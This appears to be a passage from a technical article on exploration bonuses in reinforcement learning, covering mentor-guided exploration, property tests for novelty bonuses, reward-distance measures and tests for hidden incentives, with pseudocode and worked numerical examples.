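An agent without the guarantee can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian planner with γ = 0.9 and a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives no reward until some unknown date and a reward of 1 from then on, and the planner initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to that date never coming. Trying the second action once at the start raises the planner's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability of "never" is 102/103, and another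 attempt would be worth at most 0.455. The planner therefore never tries it again, even if the rewards would have started at step 101. This is a form of lock-out, but Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

### Exploring under a mentor

Another solution is to let someone else do the exploring. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that works in episodes of fixed length. Before each one, it calculates I, the information it would expect to gain, about both the world and the mentor's habits, if a human mentor chose every action in that episode. The mentor then takes over with probability

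p = min(1, ηI),

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. With η = 1, an expected gain of 0.193 nats gives a 19 per cent chance of calling the mentor. Otherwise, the agent follows the plan with the highest expected task reward in the world it considers most likely, with no bonus.

Information therefore affects who is in control, but the agent never weighs it against coins in its own plan. A mentor who knows about the one-way door will not go through it. As the agent learns this, it stops expecting mentored episodes to reveal anything about the levers on the other side.

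The agent's reliance on the mentor fades because the total information it can expect to gain is limited. If the agent calls the mentor with probability p and expects to gain information I from doing so, the expected information from an episode is at least pI. Since I is at least p/η, this is at least p²/η. Under the agent's own beliefs, the expected total gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, H₀, so the expected sum of p² over all episodes is at most ηH₀. To bound this sum in the true world, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, divide by the prior probability the agent gave to the combination of the true world and the mentor's true policy. With ten possible worlds and ten possible policies, all combinations equally likely, and η = 1, the bound is 4.6 under the agent's beliefs and 460 in the true world.

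This limits the sum of the squares, not the number of times the agent calls the mentor. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to only 1.64, but the expected number of calls would be 7.5 after 1,000 episodes and 14.4 after a million, and would keep growing without limit. A bound of 460 on the sum of the squares allows up to about 21,400 expected calls in the first million episodes, or 2 per cent.

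The theorem also requires a prior with finite entropy over a countable list of worlds and policies, which rules out the count-based beliefs used for levers. Suppose only the mentor ever pulls one lever, once per mentored episode, and the agent is learning its payoff rate. With η = 1, p is about 1/(2N), so the count N grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. The agent calls the mentor about 1,000 times in the first million episodes and 10,000 times in the first hundred million. The share of episodes with a mentor still falls towards zero, but the sum of p² over episodes grows without limit.

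A second theorem guarantees that the agent's expected reward per episode will eventually be at least as high as the mentor's, to within any chosen margin. Both theorems assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among those the agent considers. Guaranteeing this in general would require the agent to consider so many worlds and policies that no real computer could run it.

The 2020 paper extends the idea to an agent called Mentee, which runs continuously instead of in episodes. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version on a 10-by-10 grid, where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It also earned more than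 its mentor, while handing control to the mentor on only about 7 per cent of steps.

Mentee is guaranteed only to get at least as much reward as its mentor in the long run, and its exploration is safe only if the mentor avoids danger. The agent's own actions can also be unsafe. If it wrongly believes that the room beyond the one-way door pays 2 coins a step, it will go through even without a bonus. Cohen and colleagues cite a stricter design by Kosoy, in which the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has already seen the mentor do so. That would keep the agent out of the second room if the mentor never entered it, but the design requires a finite number of states that the agent can observe fully.

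## Property tests on the bonus function

Some of the faults described so far lie in the bonus formula or its code, so a programmer can look for them before the agent acts. Property tests treat the bonus as a function from counts to a number and check rules that the number must obey. There seems to be no published test suite for exploration bonuses, so the tests below come from theorems about information gain. They apply to a function that should return novelty in nats, before the program multiplies the result by a bonus weight.

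### Choosing the counts

The test generator should produce enough cases with a total count below 1, where the usual approximation to novelty is least accurate. If it draws counts for two outcomes uniformly between 0 and 100, only about one case in 20,000 has a total that small. Drawing each count uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10,000 raises this to about one in ten. It also produces lopsided pairs such as (5, 0.1), which the test for decline needs. The number of outcomes, m, should also vary, for example from 2 to 50.

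Such small counts do occur in practice, as in the prior of the pymdp tutorial.

### Range

Novelty must lie between 0 and ln m for any positive counts.

With counts of (0.1, 0.1), the exact novelty is 0.558 nats and the ceiling is ln 2, or 0.693. The approximation (m − 1)/(2N) gives 2.5, which is well above the ceiling. An agent with counts this low expects the lever to pay either almost always or almost never. The first pull will nearly settle which, so it gives almost as much information as the answer to a fifty-fifty question, which is the most that one pull can give.

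For two outcomes, the approximation exceeds the ceiling whenever the total count is below about 0.72. With more outcomes, this threshold is higher. The pymdp tutorial's prior, for example, spreads a total count of 1 over 49 outcomes. With this prior, the approximation would give a bonus above the ceiling of ln 49 until the agent had taken the same action in the same state six times.

Testing the lower limit catches rounding errors. After 500,000 observations of each of two outcomes, novelty is about 0.0000005 nats, and the exact formula computes it by subtracting numbers near 13. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers of that size are about 0.000001 apart, so the result can be negative. The calibrated bonus requires its square root, which will produce an error if the result is negative.

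### Decline

Caron and colleagues describe information gain as naturally decreasing while the agent collects data, but a single observation can raise the bonus. A property test that requires every observation to lower it would therefore be wrong. For example, counts of (5, 0.1) give a novelty of 0.037 nats. If the rare outcome then occurs, the counts become (5, 1.1) and the novelty rises to 0.070 nats, because the agent was almost sure of the other outcome and is now less sure.

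Exact novelty can rise after an observation even when the counts are whole numbers. For example, it rises from 0.0201 nats at (20, 1) to 0.0209 at (20, 2). The approximation falls after every observation because it depends only on the total count. A test that requires novelty to fall every time would therefore accept the approximation and reject the exact formula.

The correct rule is that the bonus does not rise on average under the agent's own forecast. At (5, 0.1), the agent gives the common outcome a probability of 0.98, and seeing it would lower the bonus to 0.031. The average bonus over both outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities, is 0.0315, below the current 0.0368.

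The proof uses the fact that novelty equals the entropy of the forecast minus the average entropy of the predictions. It assumes that the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and that successive observations are independent given the parameters θ.

1. The agent's possible next beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the observations that lead to them, average to its current belief: Σ p(o) q(θ | o) = q(θ). The average entropy of the predictions is an average over the belief, so its expected value does not change.
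2. The possible next forecasts average to the current forecast in the same way. Entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. The expected entropy of the next forecast is therefore no higher than the entropy of the current one.
3. Novelty is the second quantity minus the first, so its expected value cannot rise.

The expected fall in the bonus equals the mutual information between the next observation and the one after it. At (1, 1), this is 0.1931 − 0.1365 = 0.0566 nats. Wu and colleagues use the same quantity, extended to whole plans, to measure how much robots duplicate each other's exploration.

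The average has to use the agent's forecast, because real outcomes may be more surprising than it predicts. If the rare outcome at (5, 0.1) occurs half the time, the next bonus averages 0.050, higher than the current one. A test that simulates a world and averages the results could therefore reject a correct function. The test below instead goes through every outcome and weights it by its forecast probability.

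```
test expected_decline:
    repeat 1000 times:
        m = random whole number from 2 to 50
        a = m counts, drawn on a log scale from 0.01 to 10,000
        average = 0
        for each outcome i:
            b = observe(a, i)          # the program's own update
            average = average + a[i] / sum(a) * bonus(b)
        require average <= bonus(a) + 0.000000001
```

Using the program's own update routine lets the test also catch mistakes in that routine. Suppose a program stores the total count separately and fails to increase it after an observation. Starting from (1, 1), the bonus then rises from 0.193 to 0.211 after either outcome, instead of falling to 0.137. The wrong value is still below ln 2, so the range test would not catch it.

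A bonus can pass the test for expected decline without fading. A constant passes, and so does the entropy of the forecast, by step 2 of the proof. A further test should therefore check that the bonus stays below the ceiling (m − 1)/(N + 1), which Kandemir and Çelikok prove for all counts. This ceiling falls towards zero as N grows, so any function that stays below it must too.

A function that always returns zero passes all of these tests. A program can produce such a function by treating the parameters and the observations as independent. Checking the bonus against Kandemir and Çelikok's lower bound, (m − 1)/(6N), detects this error, but the bound only applies when every count is at least 1. At counts of (5, 0.01), for example, the exact novelty is 0.008 nats, while the formula gives 0.033. The generator for this test should therefore draw counts of 1 or more directly.

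| Function | Between 0 and ln m | At most (m − 1)/(N + 1) | At least (m − 1)/(6N) | No rise on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact novelty | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| (m − 1)/(2N) | fails at low counts | fails if N is below 1 | passes | passes |
| (m − 1)/N, with the ½ left out | fails at low counts | always fails | passes | passes |
| Entropy of the forecast | passes | fails as counts grow | passes | passes |
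| Zero | passes | passes | fails | passes |

At higher counts, a programmer can use the error bound from Wu and colleagues, which places the exact value just below the approximation. At (10, 10), for example, the function must return a value between 0.0242 and 0.0250 nats. This range is narrow enough to expose most errors in a constant.

### Preference-blindness

To test whether the bonus ignores preferences, the programmer fixes a history, changes the task reward and requires exactly the same bonus.

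Computer security has a similar requirement called *non-interference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. In a program with secret inputs and public outputs, changing the secrets must not change the public outputs. Here the task reward is the secret input and the bonus is the public output. A test must compare at least two runs, because a violation is a difference between runs.

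```
test preference_blindness:
    repeat 1000 times:
        h = random history of states, actions and observations
        R = random task reward
        for each S in [-R, 10 * R, a new random task reward]:
            for each state s and action x:
                require bonus(h, s, x, R) == bonus(h, s, x, S)
```

The generator must not produce the history by running the agent, since the agent's choices depend on its reward. If the bonus code uses random numbers, both calls need the same random seed.

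Reversing the sign of the reward does not expose a bonus that depends only on the size of the rewards. The calibrated bonus from Kandemir and Çelikok contains the range of values that the agent assigns to possible next states. For a lever that pays one coin or nothing, this range is 1, and it is still 1 if each coin counts as a loss. Multiplying the reward by ten raises the range to 10 and reveals the dependence. The calibrated bonus therefore fails the full test by design, although its novelty component passes.

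Other failures are accidental. A program might divide the bonus by the average size of recent task rewards to keep the two on a similar scale. With counts of (1, 1), the bonus would be 0.193 if rewards averaged 1 and 0.0193 if they averaged 10. The programmer may not notice that the bonus depends on reward if the division is elsewhere in the code. The test should therefore cover everything between the raw history and the final bonus, including any code that sets the prior.

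A stronger safeguard is to give the bonus code no access to the task reward, either directly or through stored statistics. A function that uses only counts and a reward-independent prior cannot respond to the reward. The test is most useful where the bonus shares memory with the rest of the learner.

### Relabelling outcomes

If the programmer swaps the names "coin" and "blank" throughout, the expected gain must stay the same and the gains from individual outcomes must swap. After one coin and two blanks, another coin would provide 0.265 nats and another blank 0.072. After one blank and two coins, the two gains are swapped. The program may add the terms in a different order after relabelling, so this test should allow for small rounding differences.

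The test catches code that treats one outcome specially. It can also catch a common error with tables, where each row holds one lever's counts but the program computes novelty down the columns instead of along the rows.

| Counts for the left and right levers | Correct novelty | Novelty from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.104 and 0.193 | 0.104 and 0.193 |
| (1, 3) and (1, 1) | 0.104 and 0.193 | 0.193 and 0.104 |

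The first table of counts happens to be symmetric, so the faulty code gives the right answers for it. Relabelling the left lever's outcomes exposes the error. The generator should therefore relabel each lever's outcomes separately as well as all of them together.

For an agent that learns its task reward from scores, relabelling good and bad scores also takes the place of the preference-blindness test.

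### Adding a coin of known odds

If every observation also includes the result of a separate coin toss whose odds the agent already knows, the bonus must not change, because the agent learns nothing about its model from the toss.

The agent in the earlier example thinks a lever is equally likely to pay 50 or 80 per cent of the time. The table shows the effect of adding a fair coin. All values are in nats.

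| Quantity | Lever alone | Lever and coin |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the forecast | 0.647 | 1.341 |
| Average entropy of the predictions | 0.597 | 1.290 |
| Information gain | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The coin adds ln 2 to both entropies, and the subtraction removes it. A bonus equal to the entropy of the forecast fails the test because the coin more than doubles it. A count bonus on observations also fails. If the agent has seen an outcome 100 times, the bonus for that outcome is 1/√100, or 0.1. With the coin attached, the agent has seen each of the two combined outcomes about 50 times, and the bonus rises to about 0.141. The same test works for an ensemble of neural networks if the programmer attaches the coin to each network's prediction.

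Viteri and colleagues give two examples of rewards that fail this test. In a world with three states, every policy that maximises the entropy of the states visited goes to a random state that reveals nothing about the world, and stays there. In a world with five states, the reward is the randomness of the agent's actions plus that of the next state, and the best policies read an informative bit with a probability of only one third.

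Testing the function on counts alone can mislead. Splitting each of the counts (1, 1) evenly between heads and tails gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and raises the novelty from 0.193 to 0.5 nats. The function is correct here, because four separate counts describe an agent that does not know the coin's odds, and the extra 0.307 nats are what it expects to learn about them. The test must therefore start from the observations and include the code that turns them into counts. If the model correctly treats the coin's odds as known, that code will leave the counts at (1, 1).

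Attaching a coin flip to an observation loses no information, because anyone can recover the original observation by ignoring the coin. Nedergaard and Morales Araya require their bonuses to be invariant under changes of description that can be undone in this way, of which relabelling is the simplest.

### Tests for estimated information

When a neural network estimates the information gain, there may be no exact formula to compare it with. The closest published tests are for programs that estimate mutual information from samples. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proposed three:

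- *Independence*: the estimate is zero if the two quantities are unrelated.
- *Data processing*: summarising either quantity does not raise the estimate, and appending something computed from the same data does not change it.
- *Additivity*: two independent copies of a problem give twice the estimate for one.

Several estimators were tested on images, and none passed every test. One test checked whether the estimated information that the top rows of an image give about the whole image rises as the estimator sees more rows. Estimators that modelled the probabilities of the data did badly when there was little information, failing the independence and data-processing tests. Those that estimated ratios of probabilities directly failed the additivity test when there was a lot of information.

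Failures at low information are more worrying for an exploration bonus, because the true gain should be small for most of the agent's lifetime. An estimator that fails the independence test gives a positive estimate when there is no information, so a bonus based on it may never fade.

Later estimators may do better. *MMG* (2025), which estimates mutual information with diffusion models, reports passing its versions of the tests on images of handwritten digits, over five random seeds. *MIST* (2025) also uses the three tests on its estimator. Song and Ermon describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. An estimator that always returned twice the true value would pass all three, although the range test could catch it.

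Data processing and additivity are also useful tests for functions of counts. Three outcomes with counts (1, 1, 1) have a novelty of 0.265 nats. Merging two of them gives (1, 2) and lowers the novelty to 0.137, which satisfies the data-processing rule. If the designer divides novelty by m − 1 to remove the advantage of having many outcomes, the same merger raises the bonus from 0.133 to 0.137. This violates the rule, so the adjusted bonus no longer measures information, though it may still be useful.

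The additivity test checks that pulling two unrelated levers at once, each with counts (1, 1), gives a bonus of 2 × 0.193 = 0.386 nats. The square root of novelty fails this test. Taking the root for each lever separately gives 0.439 per lever and 0.879 in total, but adding the two novelties before taking the root gives only 0.621.

### Faults in priors and categories

All these tests take the prior and the list of outcomes as given, so they do not check whether the designer chose them well. If one lever starts at (1, 1) and another at (10, 10), both bonuses pass, even though the first lever's bonus is larger at the start.

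The lever whose lamp flashes in one of ten colours also passes. If each of its 11 outcomes starts with a count of 1, its first pull has a novelty of 0.378 nats, compared with 0.193 for a plain lever. The known-coin test does not catch this, because the agent does not know the odds of the colours. For the same reason, it misses outcomes that the designer lists but that never happen. A label that merges two states needing different actions also passes, because the bonus is correct for the label.

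A programmer can catch some of these faults by listing actions that the designer sees no reason to treat differently and testing that they all start with the same bonus. This would flag both the lever that starts at (10, 10) and the one with the lamp. It would not flag the merged states, because the program has no separate records of them to compare. The list has to come from the designer's knowledge of the task, since no theorem about information can determine which actions should start with equal bonuses.

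## Property tests on the agent's behaviour

A bonus function can pass every test on its formula and still misdirect the agent that uses it. The agent that goes through the one-way door has an exact novelty bonus, but it makes a mistake because that bonus is combined with a particular weight, discount factor and layout of rooms. Other code can also distort a sound bonus, as when GRPO rescales a tiny bonus until it has as much influence as a large one. To catch such faults, a programmer has to test the whole agent, preferably in worlds small enough that the right answer is known.

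### Solving small problems with and without the bonus

If a program freezes the counts, the bonus becomes an ordinary reward, with a fixed value for each state and action. The program can then find the best policy exactly, once for the task reward alone and once for the task reward plus the bonus. A problem with five states and three actions has 3⁵ = 243 policies that always take the same action in the same state. At least one of them is best, so the program can check them all.

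For example, suppose an agent earns 1 coin per step at home and 0.8 in a workshop. A lamp in the workshop lights at random half the time, with no effect on the coins. Moving between the two places takes one step and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the agent should stay at home or, if it starts in the workshop, go home. The table shows what it does with a novelty bonus for the lamp and a bonus weight of 2. The last column gives the larger of the task-reward losses from the two starting points.

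| Lamp counts | Bonus per step in the workshop | Best action at home | Best action in the workshop | Largest loss (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.386 | go to the workshop | stay | 2.8 |
| (2, 2) | 0.220 | stay | stay | 1.0 |
| (5, 5) | 0.095 | stay | go home | 0 |

A bonus equal to the squared prediction error, with the same weight, would pay 0.5 coins per step in the workshop at every count. The loss would stay at 2.8 coins no matter how much the agent had learned.

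A general test needs a limit on how much task reward the agent can acceptably lose. Novelty is at most (m − 1)/(N + 1) per step, so its discounted total is at most (m − 1)/((N + 1)(1 − γ)). The agent never gives up more task reward than it gains in bonus, so the loss is at most the bonus weight times that upper bound.

```
test bounded_loss:
    repeat 1000 times:
        P = random problem with 2 to 5 states and 2 or 3 actions
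        for N in [2, 10, 100, 1000, 10000]:
            b = bonuses for random counts that each add up to N
            best = solve(P, task)
            chosen = solve(P, task + w * b)
            limit = w * (m - 1) / ((N + 1) * (1 - gamma))
            for each state s:
                loss = task_value(best, s) - task_value(chosen, s)
                require loss <= limit + 0.000000001
```

In the workshop, the prediction-error bonus fails from N = 10 onwards, where the limit is 1.8 coins.

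The program should also compare the sets of best actions with and without the bonus. Once the limit is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best actions, every action that is best with the bonus must also be best without it. An action that is best without the bonus may still drop out when the bonus is added, because even a tiny difference in bonuses breaks a tie between actions that are equally good for the task.

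### Adding up the bonus around a loop

An agent that can collect more bonus by repeating a loop has a reason to keep repeating it. With a potential-based bonus, every loop that starts in state s and repeats forever has the same discounted total bonus, −Φ(s), whatever its length or route. A program can check this by listing the loops from each state in a small problem and comparing their totals.

The test catches the kind of bonus that kept the cyclist circling. Suppose the bonus is 1 for moving closer to the goal and 0 for moving away. With γ = 0.9, moving back and forth forever earns 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, while standing still earns nothing. The totals differ, so the bonus fails the test. If the bonus instead comes from a potential of 1 at the nearer point and 0 at the farther one, approaching earns 0.9 and retreating earns −1. Starting from the farther point, each lap then has a discounted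 total of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, the same as standing still.

Frozen novelty also fails, because it is never negative and some loops have more of it than others. For a fading bonus, it is more useful to measure how quickly the profit shrinks. An agent that stayed in the workshop forever would earn a bonus of 3.86 coins with the lamp counts frozen at (1, 1), but only 0.05 at (100, 100). The programmer can also unfreeze the counts and record the bonus for each lap, which should approach zero as the agent learns. An episodic count bonus fails this version of the test, because the agent earns the full amount again in every episode.

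### A mistaken proof about state-only bonuses

An exact solution can reveal errors in a proof as well as in code. In *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, Malomgré and Simoens (2025) give an agent a bonus for being in states that resemble an expert's recorded behaviour. They argue in an appendix that a bonus cannot change the best policy if it depends only on the state.

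The proof correctly splits a policy's total value into task reward and bonus. However, the agent's actions determine which states it visits, and so how much bonus it collects. The bonus can therefore affect the ranking of policies, and the proof is wrong to rule this out on the grounds that the bonus does not depend on actions.

A two-room example shows the error. An agent starts in room A, where each step pays 1 coin. It can move to room B, which pays no coins but has a bonus of 2 per step. With γ = 0.9, staying in A is worth 10. Moving to B after the first step brings 1 coin and a bonus of 18, for a total of 19. The bonus depends only on the room, yet it changes the best policy and reduces the agent's discounted coin total from 10 to 1.

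The appendix cites the potential-based theorem of Ng and colleagues, but that theorem covers rewards for *changes* in potential, which cancel over time. It doesn't apply to a reward for being in a room, because that reward doesn't cancel.

The same appendix describes a row of six states in which an agent might get stuck. The states at one end and the state at the other end each have a bonus of 1, and reaching the far end also gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the value Malomgré and Simoens use in their experiments, moving back and forth between the first two states earns a discounted return of 100, while going straight to the far end earns about 13. Getting stuck is therefore the best policy for the combined reward, which contradicts the proof. Malomgré and Simoens recommend reducing the bonus over time, which restores the original best policy once the bonus reaches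 zero, but this is true of any bonus, whether or not it depends only on the state.

### Measuring the reward left in a frozen bonus

A programmer can compare the two reward functions directly, without solving for the best policy. However, reward functions with very different values can lead to the same behaviour, because multiplying all rewards by ten or adding a potential-based bonus does not change which policies are best. A useful measure of the difference between two reward functions has to be unaffected by such changes.

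*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that can be computed without training an agent. EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential-based part. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of measures that also take account of how the environment works. One of their standard forms replaces the reward for an action with the average of

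R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the possible next states s′, where V is the value of some fixed policy under the reward R. The program then scales the results to the same size and measures the distance between them. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank every policy in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version that runs from 0 to 1, where values near 1 mean nearly opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5.

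When there is one state and a fixed policy picks levers at random, the standard form is each lever's reward minus the average. In an example with three levers, the levers give a reward 50, 80 and 20 per cent of the time, and the squared-error bonus has a weight of 2.

| Payoff rate | Task reward minus average | Weighted bonus minus average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
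| 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.36 |

The third column is the reward left in the bonus. The distance between the task reward and the sum is 0.17 by either measure. The 80 per cent lever is still the best, but the bonus has changed how the agent ranks some mixtures of levers. A positive distance is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove that the best policy has changed. With novelty instead, and 100 observations of each lever, subtracting the average leaves less than 0.0001.

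The two measures can disagree about transitions that never occur. EPIC does not use the environment's dynamics, so it includes the reward for impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these moves because they are unlike its training data. With a count-based bonus, the count for an impossible move never rises, so EPIC could include a large bonus that the agent can never collect.

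The measures also offer different guarantees. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that a small EPIC distance limits regret for optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues define regret differently. They show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret under their definition, while their own measures give both.

Both measures ignore a constant added to every reward, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists among the changes that preserve policies. Adding a constant may not preserve them if the agent can end an episode early, since extra reward at every step gives it a reason to delay. The programmer can account for this by representing the end of the episode as a state with zero reward.

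### Flat and reversed task rewards

Exact solutions leave out the learning process, so the programmer also has to run the agent. In one simple test, every outcome has the same task reward and the agent runs until saturation. If the agent still prefers some outcomes, the preference must come from the bonus or from some quirk of the learner. A second run with the bonus weight set to zero can help show which.

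Even a fading bonus can make the agent favour one lever under these conditions, because nothing else influences its choice. Suppose one lever has two possible outcomes and another, with a coloured lamp, has 11. An agent that always chooses the lever with the higher novelty will pull the one with the lamp about ten times as often as the other, or 91 per cent of the time, for as long as it runs.

The programmer can measure the strength of this preference by adding a small payment to the neglected lever. With a bonus weight of 1 and an extra 0.001 coins per pull, the agent stops choosing the lamp once its count reaches about 5,000. With a squared-error bonus, an extra 0.001 coins would never change the agent's choice, because the bonus is 0.09 coins higher on a lever with a 50 per cent chance of paying than on one with an 80 per cent chance. The smallest payment that does change the choice measures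 the hidden reward in coins.

Another test reverses the sign of the task reward and checks whether the agent's settled behaviour changes to match. The original left and right levers pay 50 and 80 per cent of the time. With a squared-error bonus weighted at 4, they are worth 1.5 and 1.44 coins under the normal reward, and 0.5 and −0.16 under the reversed one. The agent chooses the left lever both times, so the bonus determines its choice. With a weight of 2, the agent chooses correctly both times, but the bonus still favours the left lever by 0.18 coins. Passing the test shows only that the bonus's effect is smaller than the 0.3-coin difference in task reward.

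Reversing the reward can also change how much the agent explores. If its estimates start at zero and every reward is negative, untried actions look better than familiar ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and all episodes have the same length, the programmer can avoid this by replacing each reward R with 1 − R.

### Irreversible choices and different weights

Tests that measure the agent only after saturation miss earlier damage. At least one test world should therefore contain a choice like the one-way door, and the agent should face it with fresh counts. The programmer records how often the agent makes the choice and how much task reward it collects over its whole life.

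A random generator may never produce a world with states that the agent can enter but not leave. If it gives every transition a positive probability, the agent can always get back to where it started. The generator has to set some probabilities to zero and include such states.

Repeating every test with different bonus weights, including zero, can show the weight at which the bonus starts to cause problems. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to find an invisible path across a grid and remember it. Each wrong step sent it back to the start. A bonus called E3B rewarded observations unlike those from earlier in the same episode, so it reset every episode and did not fade over training. Raising its weight from 0.003 to 0.03 increased one network's success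 rate from 30 to 47.5 per cent. Two networks averaged about 22 per cent with a weight of 0.03, but at the same stage of training with a weight of 0.1 they had never succeeded, although each had only one run at the higher weight.

An agent trained without a bonus can be an unreliable baseline. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small penalty for stepping off the path, every network without a bonus failed completely, although the penalty did not change the best policy. With either of two bonuses, the two strongest networks succeeded 55 to 59 per cent of the time. One bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty and the other 0.3 times, so the bonuses did not work simply by outweighing the penalty.

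The same bonus, E3B, hurt performance when the task reward already rewarded progress along the path, lowering the average success rate from 48.6 to 38.6 per cent. Training results alone cannot show whether the bonus changed which policy was best or just made the best policy harder to learn, but solving a smaller version of the task exactly could.

### Unit tests for hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built some of the published tests closest to these in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They studied learners that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can do this by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

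They distinguish three conditions. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. They call an incentive hidden when the learner acts as if it were absent, so a hidden incentive is often desirable, whereas a hidden reward does influence the agent.

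A learner may ignore a revealed incentive just because the problem is too hard, so Krueger and colleagues made their test worlds extremely simple. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. In the second, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It is supposed to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating would show that it was giving up current reward to get more later.

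Ordinary learning algorithms generally passed, although Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed the second test. Failures became common when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. The reward was the same, but population-based training selected learners by their performance over a longer period, so it favoured those that had made their own future easier.

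An exploration bonus can go wrong in the same way if an outer process tunes its weight. Suppose the agent earns 10 coins and a bonus of 1 with one weight, and 9 coins and a bonus of 4 with another. A tuner that ranks the weights by total reward picks the second. The tuner should rank them by task reward alone, and the tests should cover the tuner too.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender, so a fix that passes a unit test may still fail in a more complicated environment.

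### A task that almost any bonus passes

Some tasks cannot expose a bad bonus. In one task that Malegaonkar and colleagues used, the agent sees ten symbols, one at a time, and then has to repeat them in reverse order. The episode ends at the first mistake. They prove that a bonus of any weight leaves the best policies for this task unchanged if it is never negative and depends only on the observations so far. If the task reward arrives only at the end of the episode, the discount factor must also be above 0.9.

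The agent controls only how long the episode lasts, not what it sees. Each correct answer increases the task reward and extends the episode, which can increase the bonus but never reduce it. A policy that answers everything correctly therefore maximises both.

In the experiments, neither bonus changed any network's success rate by more than eight percentage points. This doesn't show that the bonuses are safe, because a prediction-error bonus or a payment of 1,000 coins per step would also leave the best policy unchanged. The task could still detect a negative bonus. If each correct symbol pays 0.1 coins and each step has a bonus of −0.69, the agent's best policy is to make a mistake immediately, which ends the episode.

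A programmer can check that the tests are informative by also running them on a bonus known to be bad, such as a large prediction-error bonus. If that bonus passes, the test world needs changing.

### Searching for failures

If 1,000 random cases all pass, the programmer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such cases would fail. This applies only to the kinds of cases the generator produces. No finite test can prove that a bonus tends to zero, because the bonus might shrink up to a count of 10,000 and then level off above zero.

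Random rewards are also an inefficient way to find small faults. If each of two actions pays a random amount between 0 and 1 coin, a bonus that favours one of them by 0.002 coins changes the agent's choice in only about one case in 500. The theorem that only potential-based bonuses are safe in every world offers a better method, because the proof by Lidayan and colleagues shows how to build a failing case:

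1. Choose an action that the agent can repeat forever in the same state. Add up its discounted bonus and reverse the sign. Use the result as the potential.
2. Choose another step and subtract the potential-based bonus for that step from its actual bonus. Call the difference Δ.
3. If Δ is not zero, build a world with two routes to the repeating state, one direct and one that takes the chosen step first. Make the direct route pay Δ/2 more.

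Suppose the repeated action has a bonus of 0.005, the other step has a bonus of 0.02, and γ is 0.9. The potential is −0.05 everywhere, so a potential-based bonus would give 0.005 for the step, and Δ is 0.015. The direct route then yields 0.0075 coins more than the detour. But the bonuses total 0.065 on the detour and 0.05 on the direct route, so the agent takes the detour.

For a novelty bonus, this search will find a failure at almost any finite count, because different actions rarely have exactly the same bonus. A better test is to record the largest Δ at each count and check that it shrinks as the counts rise.

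This method finds cases where the bonus changes the best policy, but not cases where the agent fails to learn that policy. Some learning failures are too rare to find by running the agent. For example, the form of lock-out that requires 64 failures in a row would almost certainly never appear in a simulation, and only a proof can reveal it.
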